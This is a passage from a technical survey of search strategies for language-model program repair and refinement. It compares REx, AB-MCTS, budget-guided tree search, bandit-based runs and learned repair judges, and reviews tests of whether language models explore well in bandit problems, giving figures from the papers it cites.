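REx uses the same calculation to decide when to start from scratch. After one call, it can choose between the first attempt and the blank program, which has one recorded failure. With C = 20, the chance that the second call starts from scratch depends on how good the first attempt was.

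| Tests passed by the first attempt | Chance of starting again |
|---|---|
| 0% | 91% |
| 20% | 60% |
| 40% | 36% |
| 60% | 18% |
| 80% | 6% |

If fresh starts keep producing programs that fail every test, the blank program's mean falls until it equals theirs. An untouched 0% program has a mean of 1/22, and the blank program's mean, 1/(2 + N), reaches that value after 20 fresh starts. REx starts repairing the failed programs earlier than this, because it picks the program with the highest draw, and many weak programs together have many chances to produce it. After ten fresh starts that all score 0%, the blank program's mean is still nearly twice that of any other program, but the chance of another fresh start is only about 26%, with the other 74% spread over the ten failed programs.

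These probabilities are not realistic forecasts. Hard problems took dozens or hundreds of calls, so few of their programs that scored 80% can have had a 77% chance of being solved by a single repair. Tang and colleagues call the starting beliefs optimistic. The inaccuracy matters less because REx uses the probabilities only to rank programs against each other.

### The 2024 experiments

Tang and colleagues tested REx on three kinds of problem, mainly with GPT-4. They used 60 problems from each of the three difficulty levels in APPS, a collection of programming puzzles, with up to 300 calls per problem. They also used 40 puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which a few examples show how one grid of coloured squares turns into another. For these they set a limit of 64 calls and gave the model a human-written description of each rule as a hint.

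The third set contained 38 loops from arithmetic programs, and the task was to find a loop invariant for each. A loop invariant is a statement that is true before a loop starts, stays true after every pass, and is strong enough to prove that the program does what it should. For example, suppose x starts at −50 and, while x is negative, the loop adds y to x and then 1 to y. The invariant "x is negative or y is positive" proves that y is positive at the end. It holds at the start, each pass preserves it, and when the loop stops x is no longer negative, so y must be positive. A program called Z3 checked the three conditions, and the repair prompt included the conditions that had failed.

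The experiments compare REx with three other search methods. Greedy search always refines the program with the highest pass rate. Breadth-first search refines each program a fixed number of times, one level at a time. Fixed-width search writes a fixed number of initial programs and then repairs them in turn, never refining the same program twice. None of the three spends its whole budget on writing new programs from scratch, so the experiments don't show how REx compares with that approach.

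REx matched the best earlier results with fewer language model calls. It needed about half as many on the hardest APPS problems and between a fifth and a half as many on loop invariants. On ARC, it reduced calls by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6. It saved no calls on the easiest APPS problems. The project's page, *REx*, gives the range as 10% to 80% fewer calls.

Each method has a setting to tune, and Tang and colleagues ranked every combination of method and setting by the average of its final solve rate and its solve rate over the whole run.

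| Problems | Settings ranked | REx with C = 20 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS, competition level | 12 | 1st | 6th (fixed width) |
| ARC | 14 | 2nd | 4th (fixed width) |
| Loop invariants | 12 | 3rd | 4th (greedy) |
| APPS, interview level | 12 | 4th | 1st (greedy) |
| APPS, introductory level | 12 | 11th | 1st (greedy) |

On the hardest APPS problems, all five REx settings, with C from 5 to 100, beat every rival. The recommended setting came almost last on the easiest problems, where the best program so far is usually worth repairing and exploration wastes calls. The ranks are rough, since one problem out of 60 moves a solve rate by 1.7 percentage points. A larger C is not always safer. C = 100 came first on loop invariants but ninth of twelve on ARC with the limit raised to 200 calls.

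REx found 28 of the 38 invariants. G-CLN, a specialised learning system, found 24 according to the paper's table, though the text gives 60.5%, which would be 23. An earlier GPT-4 system found 11, and Z3's built-in engine found 5. G-CLN relied on features chosen by hand for each program and on running the code many times, while REx used only the source code. REx solved ten loops that G-CLN missed, and G-CLN solved six that REx missed, including all three programs that sum geometric sequences.

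REx also outperformed the competing methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, but with a full budget it solved only modestly more problems. Its benefit is mainly lower cost, and Tang and colleagues expected progress on the hardest problems to come from better models rather than better search.

### Later uses and an outside test

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025) used REx as one component of their search in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*. They set C = 20 and generated 6,000 programs for each of the 400 ARC test puzzles, either all from scratch or half from scratch and half as REx repairs. The mixed search solved more puzzles with all five models, raising the share solved from 5.6% to 14.3% for the smallest and from 19.8% to 26.3% for the largest. This is good evidence for repair but little evidence about the choice rule, because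 they didn't try another way of choosing what to repair.

They also changed the algorithm in ways that suggest where it is awkward to use at scale. REx picks one program at a time, which is slow, so they generated four repairs from each prompt and ran four separate searches in parallel. They also discarded any program that crashed, reasoning that the model learns little from a crashed program.

*TGPR* (2025) applies the same Beta formula during training, with a reward in place of the pass rate, to choose which programs to repair when generating a model's training data. The trained model then answers without search. In a later version, *From Search to Policy*, this raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt by up to 4.4 percentage points over GRPO, a standard training method.

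Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct outside test of REx in *Make Every Expansion Count*. They built a rival, CodeTriage, a small language model that reads the test output, a diagnosis of the failure and a description of each proposed repair, then predicts how many steps each repair is from a solution. They had the open model Qwen3-Coder-30B generate every repair up to four steps deep, with three repairs per program, and then replayed each search rule on the same 5,001 repair trees, all of which contained a solution.

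| Rule | Average number of repairs until a solution |
|---|---|
| CodeTriage | 11.5 |
| REx | 14.9 |
| Random choice | 16.5 |
| Highest pass rate | 17.0 |
| Breadth-first | 17.1 |

REx beat random choice by about 10%, while always repairing the program with the highest pass rate did no better than random. But the test left out much of what REx does. Each program had only three possible repairs, so it left the list after three failures, and there were no fresh starts. With C = 10, the value that worked best in tuning, a program with an 80% pass rate must fail four times before it falls below one with a 60% pass rate. The test is therefore better evidence about REx's use of the pass rate than about its handling of long runs of failure.

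The gap shrank when Sharony and colleagues tested the rules with eleven other models, most of them recent. With 16 repairs allowed, CodeTriage solved 84.8% of problems and REx 83.8%. These models fixed 49% of the faulty programs at the first attempt, before the rules had many programs to choose from.

### What the pass rate misses

The prior assumes that a program passing more tests is closer to being correct. This is often true, but a program can fail one test because of a typo or because its whole approach is wrong. On a yes-or-no problem, code that always prints "No" may pass half the tests. The score is also coarse when there are few tests. One of the paper's example prompts reports two tests, so a faulty program can score only 0 or 0.5.

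Sharony and colleagues give a case where the pass rate was misleading. The task, which had seven tests, was to find how many jobs fit within a time limit. Two repairs of the first attempt passed five tests, but neither led to a correct program within the four-step limit. A third repair passed only three tests, but both solutions in the tree came from it. CodeTriage found a solution after 14 repairs, while the best score-based rule took about 41 on average. Under REx with C = 20, each of the five-test programs would need 14 failures before its mean dropped below that of the three-test program.

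Sharony and colleagues measured how much reading the failure helps. When they removed the text from CodeTriage's input and left only numbers such as the pass rate and the depth in the tree, the average number of repairs needed rose from 11.8 to 17.1 on a separate set of problems. Tang and colleagues had expected something like this, and they suggest giving some tests more weight, giving credit for nearly correct output, and using a bandit method that takes the problem, the program and its repair history into account.

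### Credit only for a finished solution

REx counts a repair as a failure unless it passes every test. If a repair lifts a program from 40% to 80%, the parent's N goes up by one, exactly as it would if the repair had broken the program. The new program joins the list with a high prior of its own, but the parent's distribution doesn't reflect the improvement. Suppose two programs both pass 40% of tests, and three repairs of one have reached 80% while three repairs of the other have dropped to 0%. With C = 20, both parents have the distribution Beta(9, 16), so REx is equally likely to repair either one again.

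This matters when solutions are several steps away, and how often that happens depends on the model. In the trees that Qwen3-Coder-30B generated, 27% of starting programs had a solution one step away and 45% had one two to four steps away. With a stronger model, Nemotron-Cascade 2, the figures were 58% and 33%. Sharony and colleagues also tried having CodeTriage rank repairs only by the predicted chance that the next program would be correct, which is close to REx's idea of reward. CodeTriage then needed an average of 13.6 repairs instead of 11.8. The effect could differ for REx, whose priors reward partial progress indirectly.

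REx can still get stuck because it treats every program as a separate arm with its own failure count. If a repair of an 80% program returns a near copy that fails the same test, the copy starts with no failures and a mean of 0.77. If all seven failed repairs in the worked example had been such copies, seven new programs would have a mean of 0.77, and REx would be very unlikely to draw the untouched 60% program. Something similar may happen in real searches, since one search tree in the paper contains about a dozen programs at 80% before the solution appears. FunSearch avoids this problem by grouping programs with identical results into one cluster.

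## When is it better to start afresh, to branch out or to keep refining?

REx uses assumed probabilities to weigh a fresh start against another repair, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much the choice depends on them. Suppose a search has 20 model calls, and each fresh draft has a 5% chance of solving the problem. Of the drafts that fail, 30% are near misses, which a refinement fixes with probability q, and the other 70% can't be fixed. The table shows the chance that at least one of the 20 calls succeeds.

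| Plan | q = 0.4 | q = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 fresh drafts | 64% | 64% |
| 10 drafts, each refined once | 83% | 62% |
| 1 draft, refined 19 times | 33% | 32% |

The first refinement of a failed draft succeeds with probability 0.3q, so it is a better choice than writing another draft when q is above one sixth. Further refinements of the same draft are less likely to succeed, because each failure makes it more likely that the draft was never a near miss. With q = 0.4, the first refinement succeeds 12% of the time, the second 8%, the third 5% and the fourth 3%.

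All three plans treat every failed draft the same way. If the score showed which drafts were near misses, the search could refine those until they worked and replace the rest. It would then succeed 94% of the time with q = 0.15, and almost always with q = 0.4. So a score that identifies near misses helps more than choosing the best fixed split.

Nobody knows these probabilities in advance, and they vary from problem to problem. This is the argument for adaptive allocation, which uses the results so far to choose where the next call goes.

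### Repair against fresh attempts

Any second attempt may succeed by luck, so a fair test of repair compares it with an equal number of fresh attempts. Olausson, Inala and colleagues ran this comparison on 300 APPS problems in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). With GPT-4, ten drafts, each repaired once, solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 fresh drafts. Two drafts, each repaired ten times, solved 0.97 times as many as 22 fresh drafts. Results varied between models and datasets, partly because a model repairs well on the same problems where a fresh draft is likely to work.

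Better feedback helped much more than extra repairs. Olausson and colleagues asked 16 programmers to explain what was wrong with 40 of GPT-4's faulty programs. When GPT-4 used these explanations, 52.6% of its repairs passed the tests, compared with 33.3% when it used its own. GPT-4's explanations were obviously wrong in 32 of 80 cases, while the programmers' were in 7 of 80.

Small models can do worse when the prompt includes their failed attempts. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) compared fresh retries with three kinds of repair prompt on 378 short programming problems. The first repair prompt showed the failed program with a notice that it was wrong, the second added the test output, and the third also asked for a written diagnosis. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the problems with up to eight fresh retries, but 68.8% with each of the repair prompts. With a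 7-billion-parameter model, the four methods were statistically tied.

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model shown its failed program tends to write nearly the same program again. This happened in 33% to 68% of repairs, but in 2% to 14% of fresh retries. Anchoring was about as strong in the larger models, but it did less harm because their failed drafts were better. Across six model configurations, the loss was smaller where the first draft was more often correct. This suggests that repair is a better choice with today's stronger models, though Verma tested no model larger than 7 billion parameters.

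Verma also found no measurable benefit from including the test output. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, agrees that showing small models their failing code again does not help, but found that giving them concrete counterexamples from running the code does.

A more targeted repair rewrites only the lines that probably contain the fault. Jha (2026), in *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, tested this on 488 failed programs from three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters. Fault localisation ranks the lines of a program by which tests execute them. The suspicion score of a line is

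n_f / √(N_f × (n_f + n_p)),

where N_f is the number of failing tests, and n_f and n_p are the numbers of failing and passing tests that execute the line. Suppose two tests fail. A line that only those two tests execute scores 2/√(2 × 2) = 1, while a line that six passing tests also execute scores 2/√(2 × 8) = 0.5.

Jha removed the most suspicious lines and had the model fill the gap without changing the surrounding code. In one control, the model wrote a new solution from scratch, and in another it rewrote randomly chosen lines of the same length. Each method had 16 attempts per program.

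| Method | Attempts that succeeded | Attempts that reproduced the failed program | Distinct programs per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solution | 10.1% | 10.2% | 0.83 |
| Rewrite the most suspicious lines | 4.3% | 48.9% | 0.23 |
| Rewrite random lines | 1.1% | 41.4% | 0.31 |

Rewriting suspicious lines used only 22 new tokens per attempt, compared with 371 for a fresh solution, but all 16 targeted attempts together solved only 6.8% of the programs, fewer than a single fresh attempt did. Rewriting five lines at a time instead of one nearly stopped the model from reproducing the old code, but fresh attempts still did better. They also did clearly better with two of the three models and with a fourth that Jha added later. With the third, Google's Gemma 4, the difference was small and could easily be chance.

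These results cover the 177 programs in which Jha could locate a suspicious region using extra tests that a user would not normally have. With only the visible tests, localisation worked for 44 of the 488 programs, and the two methods did not clearly differ on those. Another 212 programs passed every visible test and failed only hidden ones, so a search guided by the visible tests could not have detected their errors. Jha's targeted repairs also used no error message or diagnosis, so the study is stronger evidence against narrow edits than against the fuller refinement prompts that REx uses.

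Fresh starts do worse than repairs when a task has many steps and a restart throws away correct work. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failures of systems in which several language models cooperate on web tasks. Its method replayed a failed run up to a suspicious step, gave the model evidence of what had gone wrong there, and let the run continue. Doing this once repaired 20.15% of the failures, while restarting the whole task, with or without written feedback, repaired at most 6.90% in three attempts. The comparison may understate the value of restarts, because the study used a temperature of 0, which makes repeated runs more alike.

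### Depth against breadth

When each call builds on earlier ones, a search must also choose how many candidates to try at each step. Xing, He and colleagues (2026), in *Compute Allocation for Self-Evolving LLMs*, measured the effect of this choice on three geometric problems. The first is to find the best packing of 26 circles. The second is to place 16 points so that the ratio of the largest distance between any two points to the smallest is as low as possible. The third, the Heilbronn triangle problem, is to place 11 points so that the smallest triangle they form is as large as possible. A score of 1 matches the best published solution.

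In each of T generations, the model wrote N new versions of the best program so far, so the budget was C = T × N calls. T = 1 is pure sampling and N = 1 is a single chain of refinements. With 128 calls and a model of 8 billion parameters, the best choice of T and N scored about 0.12 higher than pure sampling on circle packing and 0.10 higher on the distance problem.

The best split differed between the problems. For circle packing, many splits with a large T did almost equally well. The distance problem needed a balance, which Xing and colleagues describe with a fitted formula for the average final score V:

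log(1 − V) = β₀ + a log T + b log N + c log T log N.

A clearly negative c means that depth and breadth help most in combination. For the 8-billion-parameter model on the distance problem, the fitted values were β₀ = −0.590, a = −0.208, b = −0.290 and c = −0.106. With these values, the best way to split 512 calls is about 15 generations of 33 programs. The gap to the best published solution is then 0.04, compared with 0.09 for pure sampling and 0.15 for a single chain. Xing and colleagues suggest that breadth matters when the model rarely proposes the right kind of algorithm, because refinement can improve that algorithm only once a candidate has started from it.

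The formula describes these runs, and the researchers do not claim that it predicts others. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) varied the number of children per step at a fixed budget and also found no split between breadth and depth that was best everywhere. Extra depth helped mainly when the line of programs was already promising. Otherwise, it could commit the search to a weak line.

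### Deciding at each step

Adaptive Branching Monte Carlo Tree Search (AB-MCTS), from Misaki and colleagues, chooses between depth and breadth as the search runs. It keeps candidates in a tree whose root is the original problem. At each node it either generates a new child or moves down to an existing one and chooses again. New children of the root are fresh answers, and all others are refinements.

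Thompson sampling makes the choice, as in REx, but the beliefs are about scores instead of the chance of a complete solution. In the simpler version, the belief about each option starts as Beta(0.5, 0.5), and each score r adds r to the first parameter and 1 − r to the second. Suppose three fresh answers have scored 0.8, 0 and 0.2, and two refinements have scored 0.8 and 0.9. The belief about fresh answers is Beta(1.5, 2.5), with a mean of 0.38, and the belief about refinement is Beta(2.2, 0.8), with a mean of 0.73. The search will usually refine, but with so few scores it will sometimes write a fresh answer.

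The other version, AB-MCTS-M, fits a statistical model in which each branch has its own average score and individual results vary around it. It uses the spread of the existing averages to estimate how well a new branch might score. If some branches are much better than others, a new one might be very good, so the search is more likely to try one.

Unlike REx, both versions give a branch credit for partial progress. If refinements of a program keep reaching 80%, later choices favour that branch even if none of them solves the problem. This assumes that a branch's average score predicts its later scores. That assumption can fail when a branch contains many good programs that cannot be improved further.

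Misaki and colleagues tested AB-MCTS on programming contest problems, using visible tests to score attempts during the search and hidden tests to judge the final result. With DeepSeek-V3, it did about as well as repeated sampling and ordinary tree search at small budgets, and clearly better only beyond 64 calls. With GPT-4o, it was ahead for most budgets. On three machine learning competitions with 128 calls, AB-MCTS generally beat repeated sampling, but the AB-MCTS-M variant did slightly worse than repeated sampling on one of them.

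These methods ignore how much budget remains, although a new branch is worth little if no calls are left to refine it. Miyamoto, Oba and Okazaki (2026), in *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, address this with Budget-Guided MCTS (BG-MCTS). Let ρ be the fraction of the token budget still unspent. At each position, the score for opening a new branch is

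μ + λρσ²,

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the existing children's scores and λ is a constant, set to 1 in the experiments. If two children have scored 0.2 and 0.8, this is 0.59 at the start of the search and 0.51 when a tenth of the budget remains. The bonus for visiting little-tried branches also shrinks in proportion to ρ, while a bonus for depth grows. The search therefore begins wide and ends by completing its best lines of reasoning.

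Miyamoto and colleagues tested BG-MCTS on hard mathematics problems, using a separate model with 7 billion parameters to score the reasoning. The table shows the percentage solved with 30,000 output tokens per problem.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 22.4 | 49.3 | 73.1 |
| Refining one answer repeatedly | 24.1 | 49.0 | 73.9 |
| Repeated sampling | 45.0 | 70.2 | 76.6 |
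| AB-MCTS-M | 34.3 | 65.9 | 76.6 |
| Ordinary tree search | 43.0 | 65.9 | 79.1 |
| BG-MCTS | 44.3 | 71.1 | 80.9 |

BG-MCTS beat ordinary tree search with every model. It also beat repeated sampling by 4.3 points with the largest model and by 0.9 with Qwen2.5, but did worse than repeated sampling with Llama. Refining one answer barely helped, and AB-MCTS-M never beat repeated sampling. Miyamoto and colleagues point out that AB-MCTS's designers reported its best results with richer feedback and larger budgets. The scoring model also gave nearly all-or-nothing scores here, so it could reject clearly poor reasoning but not rank partial solutions finely.

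AB-MCTS did better when test results were the score. In Sharony and colleagues' comparison on fixed trees of program repairs, the better of its two simple versions needed 14.6 repairs on average, fewer than REx or any other rule except CodeTriage.

### Sharing a budget between runs

Even with a good split, a search can settle early on a poor idea. Xing and colleagues ran the same single-chain search ten times with an 8-billion-parameter model and found that several runs on the distance and triangle problems stopped improving at low scores. Their method, BaSE (Bandit-based Self-Evolving), starts ten separate runs and treats each as an arm of a bandit. The reward is the score of the run's latest program, and the bandit rule chooses which run receives the next call.

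They compared three bandit rules, including Thompson sampling, with two rules that divide calls between the ten runs without using scores. The table shows average scores after 512 calls. The island column gives the best of three open-source evolutionary systems that use islands, as FunSearch does.

| Model and problem | Single greedy search | Best island system | Ten runs, random choice | Ten runs, Thompson sampling |
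|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, circles | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3 8B, distances | 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.970 | 0.960 |
| Qwen3 8B, triangles | 0.678 | 0.738 | 0.715 | 0.874 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, circles | 0.843 | 0.831 | 0.933 | 0.953 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, distances | 0.842 | 0.725 | 0.904 | 0.863 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, triangles | 0.254 | 0.151 | 0.168 | 0.439 |
| Qwen3 14B, circles | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 1.000 |
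| Qwen3 14B, distances | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

In the main reported result, BaSE scores 12.3% higher on average than the strongest island system. The published scores match this figure if you take the best of the three bandit rules in each row. Thompson sampling alone gives 10.9%, and choosing a run at random gives 4.5%, so some of the gain comes from having ten runs. Random choice beat Thompson sampling on two of the eight rows.

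The largest gains were on the triangle problem, but they are also the least certain. Thompson sampling's average with Qwen3 8B has a standard error of 0.17, about as large as its lead over random choice. The evidence that it saves calls is better, because it reached the same target scores in about 40% fewer generations than random choice. When a model could already solve the problem, as Qwen3 could with circle packing, there was almost nothing left to gain.

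BaSE assumes that a run with high scores so far will continue to do well. A run stuck at 0.95 keeps earning rewards of about 0.95, however, and can attract more calls than a run at 0.8 that is still improving. Ishikawa, Loyola and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB*, deal with a similar problem when choosing between refinement prompts. In their bandit method, the expected reward of a prompt after N uses is

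μ × exp(−fN),

where μ is its initial value and f its rate of decay. With f = 0.2, a prompt keeps only 37% of its initial value after five uses. The method learns the decay while it runs, and its results on arithmetic and rewriting tasks were worse without this part.

Another remedy is to end a run when it stops improving. *FlashEvolve*, a method in *Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (2026), divides a token budget between independent sessions, returns to the best program, and restarts when a session has gone too long without progress.

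### Learning to judge a proposed repair

The methods above evaluate a repair only after making it. CodeTriage, a small model built by Sharony and colleagues, estimates a repair's value beforehand. It uses a description of the proposed edit to predict how many steps, including that edit, the program needs to reach a solution. The search then carries out the edit with the highest estimated value.

Sharony and colleagues trained the small model on trees of repairs whose outcomes they already knew. When a branch contained no solution, they trained the model only on the fact that any solution was further away than the branch's depth limit, because a longer search might have found one.

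If the search can go b steps deeper, the value of an edit is

s = (F(1) + F(2) + … + F(b)) / b,

where F(m) is the predicted probability of a solution within m steps. Suppose three steps remain. Edit A has a 10% chance of solving the problem at once, a 60% chance within two steps and a 70% chance within three, so its value is 0.47. Edit B has a 40% chance of solving it at once and no chance later, so its value is 0.40. The search tries A first, although B is more likely to work immediately.

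CodeTriage therefore relies less on the pass rate, but it assumes that text that signalled a short path in training will also do so for new problems and new repair models. This assumption mostly held. Across eleven repair models not seen in training, CodeTriage's average success rate over budgets of 1 to 36 repairs was 82.5%, compared with 81.6% for the best rival on each model. It led on all eleven models, by at most 2.1 points, and the lead was significant on nine.

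In the fixed-tree comparison, where the repair model was the one used in training, CodeTriage needed 21% fewer repairs than AB-MCTS and 12% fewer output tokens than REx, the rival that used the fewest tokens. When CodeTriage was trained on only 1% of the data, its average number of repairs rose from 11.9 to 14.7, roughly the same as AB-MCTS, which needs no training. CodeTriage chooses only among edits to programs it already has, so it offers no way to decide when to abandon them all and write a fresh solution.

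### Using the search only in training

Searching when the model is used takes many calls for every problem. *TGPR* instead applies REx's formula only during training, to grow a tree of failed and successful repairs. A 7-billion-parameter model then learns from this tree.

The score that guides this tree is the fraction of tests passed plus a measure of similarity to a reference solution. The sum can reach 2, so it needs rescaling before it is used in a formula designed for values between 0 and 1. The similarity term can also mislead the search, because a program that resembles the reference is not always closer to correct. A correct program written in an unusual way, with a similarity of 0.3, scores 1.3, while a near copy of the reference that fails half the tests, with a similarity of 0.9, scores 1.4.

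Compared with GRPO, the same kind of training without the tree, TGPR raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 26.8% to 31.0% on one set of short programming tasks, and from 15.1% to 18.9% on APPS. Its largest gain was on APPS with ten attempts per problem, from 34.2% to 46.7%. The later version, *From Search to Policy*, covers more benchmarks, including recent contest problems less likely to have appeared in training data, and reports gains of at most 5.2 percentage points with ten attempts.

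## Do language models explore well on their own?

Ordinary code decides what FunSearch, ReEvo and REx build on next, but how much OPRO explores depends on whether the language model varies the best instruction in its prompt or writes one unlike any already there.

Bandit problems are a simple test of exploration because researchers can compare a model's choices with those of known good algorithms. In an in-context bandit test, the prompt describes the arms and lists earlier choices with their rewards, and the model chooses the next arm.

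### The 2024 bandit tests

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a five-armed bandit problem. The best arm gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4, and most runs lasted 100 rounds. The researchers varied the story in the prompt (pressing buttons or showing adverts), whether the prompt hinted at the need to explore, and whether it gave the history as a raw list or as an average for each arm. They also varied whether the model could reason before answering, and whether it named one arm or gave a probability for each. They tested GPT-3.5 on 48 combinations of prompt and temperature, and GPT-4, which cost far more, on ten.

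When the model failed, it usually abandoned the best arm for good, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues call a suffix failure. They counted the runs in which the model never chose the best arm in the second half of the run.

This can happen to a greedy player, who tries each arm once and then always picks the arm with the highest average. The best arm gives no reward on its first try with probability 0.4, and at least one of the other four gives a reward with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 0.87. When both happen, the best arm's average is 0 and another arm's average stays above 0, so the player never returns to the best arm. This alone makes 35% of runs fail.

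A second, rarer failure was to keep choosing all the arms about equally often without settling on one. The table measures this as five times the share of choices that went to the least-used arm, so 1 means an even split. It compares GPT-4 with the greedy player, Thompson sampling and UCB (upper confidence bound), which adds a bonus to the average reward of each little-tried arm.

| Player | Runs that never chose the best arm in the second half | Evenness of choices |
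|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 |
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt, but answering with probabilities | 0% | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 with a hint to explore, averages and reasoning | 0% | 0.33 |

Only the combination of model and prompt in the last row explored satisfactorily. In a longer test of 40 runs with 200 rounds each, it had a suffix failure in 3% of runs. This rose to 12% when the prompt gave the raw history instead of the averages.

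In short runs, the problem did not show up in total reward. In the same longer test, the version with the raw history had the higher median reward, because most of its runs settled quickly on the best arm and the few that never found it barely affect a median. When GPT-4 played 500 rounds with the basic prompt, more than 60% of 20 runs had a suffix failure, and its reward was clearly lower than that of the standard algorithms. Most GPT-4 combinations had only ten runs, so the individual percentages are rough, but the gap between 50% and 1% is too wide to be chance.

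### Exploring and exploiting separately

A player can miss the best arm by gathering too little information or by misreading the information it has. Harris and Slivkins (2025) tested exploration and exploitation separately in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, with models up to GPT-5.2.

One test of exploitation gave the model a finished history with the same number of recorded rewards for each of five arms and asked which arm had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often answered incorrectly, especially when the history was long or the top two averages were close. This partly explains why they failed the 2024 tests unless the prompt contained the averages. GPT-5-mini answered every puzzle correctly.

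The models did worse when the best arm depended on the situation, for example when two numbers on a screen changed the reward from each button. GPT-5 models beat GPT-4 models of similar size, but linear regression, a basic statistical method, beat them all. It also did best on a text puzzle where the true relationship was not linear, although it found the best action only 70% of the time. OPRO's task resembles these harder puzzles because every instruction in its history is different, so the proposer cannot average repeated results and has to work out which features of the wording matter.

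The models were much better at suggesting what to try. In one test, Mistral 7B picked ten films for a user out of 1,682, and a UCB algorithm then spent 1,000 rounds finding out which of them the user rated highest. The total reward was 735, compared with 570 for ten random films. In another test, GPT-4o read a research paper's abstract and suggested five titles. Across six areas of physics, their average similarity to the real title was between 0.68 and 0.83, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for titles that a standard retrieval method picked from other papers.

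In these tests the model made its suggestions before any rewards came in. The results show that it can use its knowledge to narrow a huge space to a few good candidates, but not that it can tell when to give up on one. They support the approach in FunSearch and REx, where the model proposes candidates and code allocates the trials.

### Do newer models still fail?

Some newer models now match the standard algorithms on the simplest problems. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used three arms with average rewards of 75, 50 and 25, and gave the models the average for each arm. When the arms had random strings as names, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Qwen3-32B did about as well as UCB.

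The result changed when the arms had meaningful names. The table shows regret when the models were choosing clothes to recommend, where 0 means always choosing the best arm and 1 means always choosing the worst. The helpful names correctly ranked the arms as "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest", and the misleading names swapped "Highest" and "Lowest". The rewards had no random variation, so trying each arm once revealed which was best.

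| Player | Random names | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

OLMo chose the arm named "Highest" in every round, even when it gave the lowest reward, and so never learned that the others gave more. These names had little effect on Gemini, but names that drew on knowledge about clothes misled it too and raised its regret to 0.56. Each figure is an average of only ten runs.

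In a search over instructions or programs, every candidate has a meaning, so the model's expectations can conflict with the scores in the same way. The code that runs the search can also make use of this effect. FunSearch's version numbers and ReEvo's "better" and "worse" labels are helpful because the systems assign them from the scores.

The models also explored much more when Austin and colleagues made the average rewards negative (−25, −50 and −75) but kept the gaps between the arms the same. The effect was weaker for Gemini, which already explored fully in most settings. How much a model explores may therefore depend on whether a search presents, say, a route's score as a positive or a negative number.

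Models that answer without reasoning still settle too early. In *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads*, Wang, Ward and Zhang (2026) allowed GPT-4.1, DeepSeek and Gemini 2.5 a single token per choice between two arms. When both arms gave a reward 25% of the time, the models at temperature 0 gave at least 80% of their choices to one arm in 90% to 97% of runs. This did not reduce their expected reward, since the arms were equal, but it shows how little they checked. When one arm gave a reward 75% of the time, they found it and rarely tried the other again, even after a loss. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2 made it switch more often, but, as in OPRO's temperature tests, the extra randomness was a poor substitute for exploration, and Gemini's share of choices for the better arm fell from 98% to 65%.

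Reasoning helps models interpret evidence more than it helps them gather it. *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) separated the two skills in a game with four buttons. One button lights up red 90% of the time and the others 50%. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then names the odd one. Only the final answer counts, so pressing a button is useful only for the information it gives.

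The researchers compared each player with an optimal one, who is right 67.8% of the time, and split the shortfall into two parts. They calculated how often a perfect reasoner would be right using the player's own button presses. The gap between the optimal player's success rate and the perfect reasoner's is the loss from poor sampling, and the rest of the shortfall is the loss from poor inference. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points and the sampling loss by 3.0. The best models matched the 46 human players at about 61% overall, but every model was worse than people at choosing which buttons to press.

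The optimal player in this game always presses the available button that is currently most likely to be the odd one, whether or not it is unfamiliar. Without extended reasoning, GPT-5 pressed buttons almost regardless of the evidence, so its problem was poorly directed search rather than a lack of variety.

The test closest to real optimisation gives the clearest evidence that the problem persists. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 choose experiments on proteins, chemical reactions and materials. Each model had ten rounds to pick 3 to 10 candidates from a set of 301 to 159,129, and all earlier results stayed in the prompt. Because the researchers already had the measurements, they could replay the same problem many times and compare the models with established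 statistical methods.

No language model set-up matched the best statistical method on average over the seven datasets, although the models beat it on two of them. The models mentioned exploring in 92% of their reasoning traces, but how strongly they expressed this intention did not predict how novel their choices were. They picked candidates that differed from earlier ones in few components. All but one of the statistical methods picked candidates that differed more, and the exception only makes random single changes to the best candidate so far. Reasoning made the models stay closer to earlier candidates.

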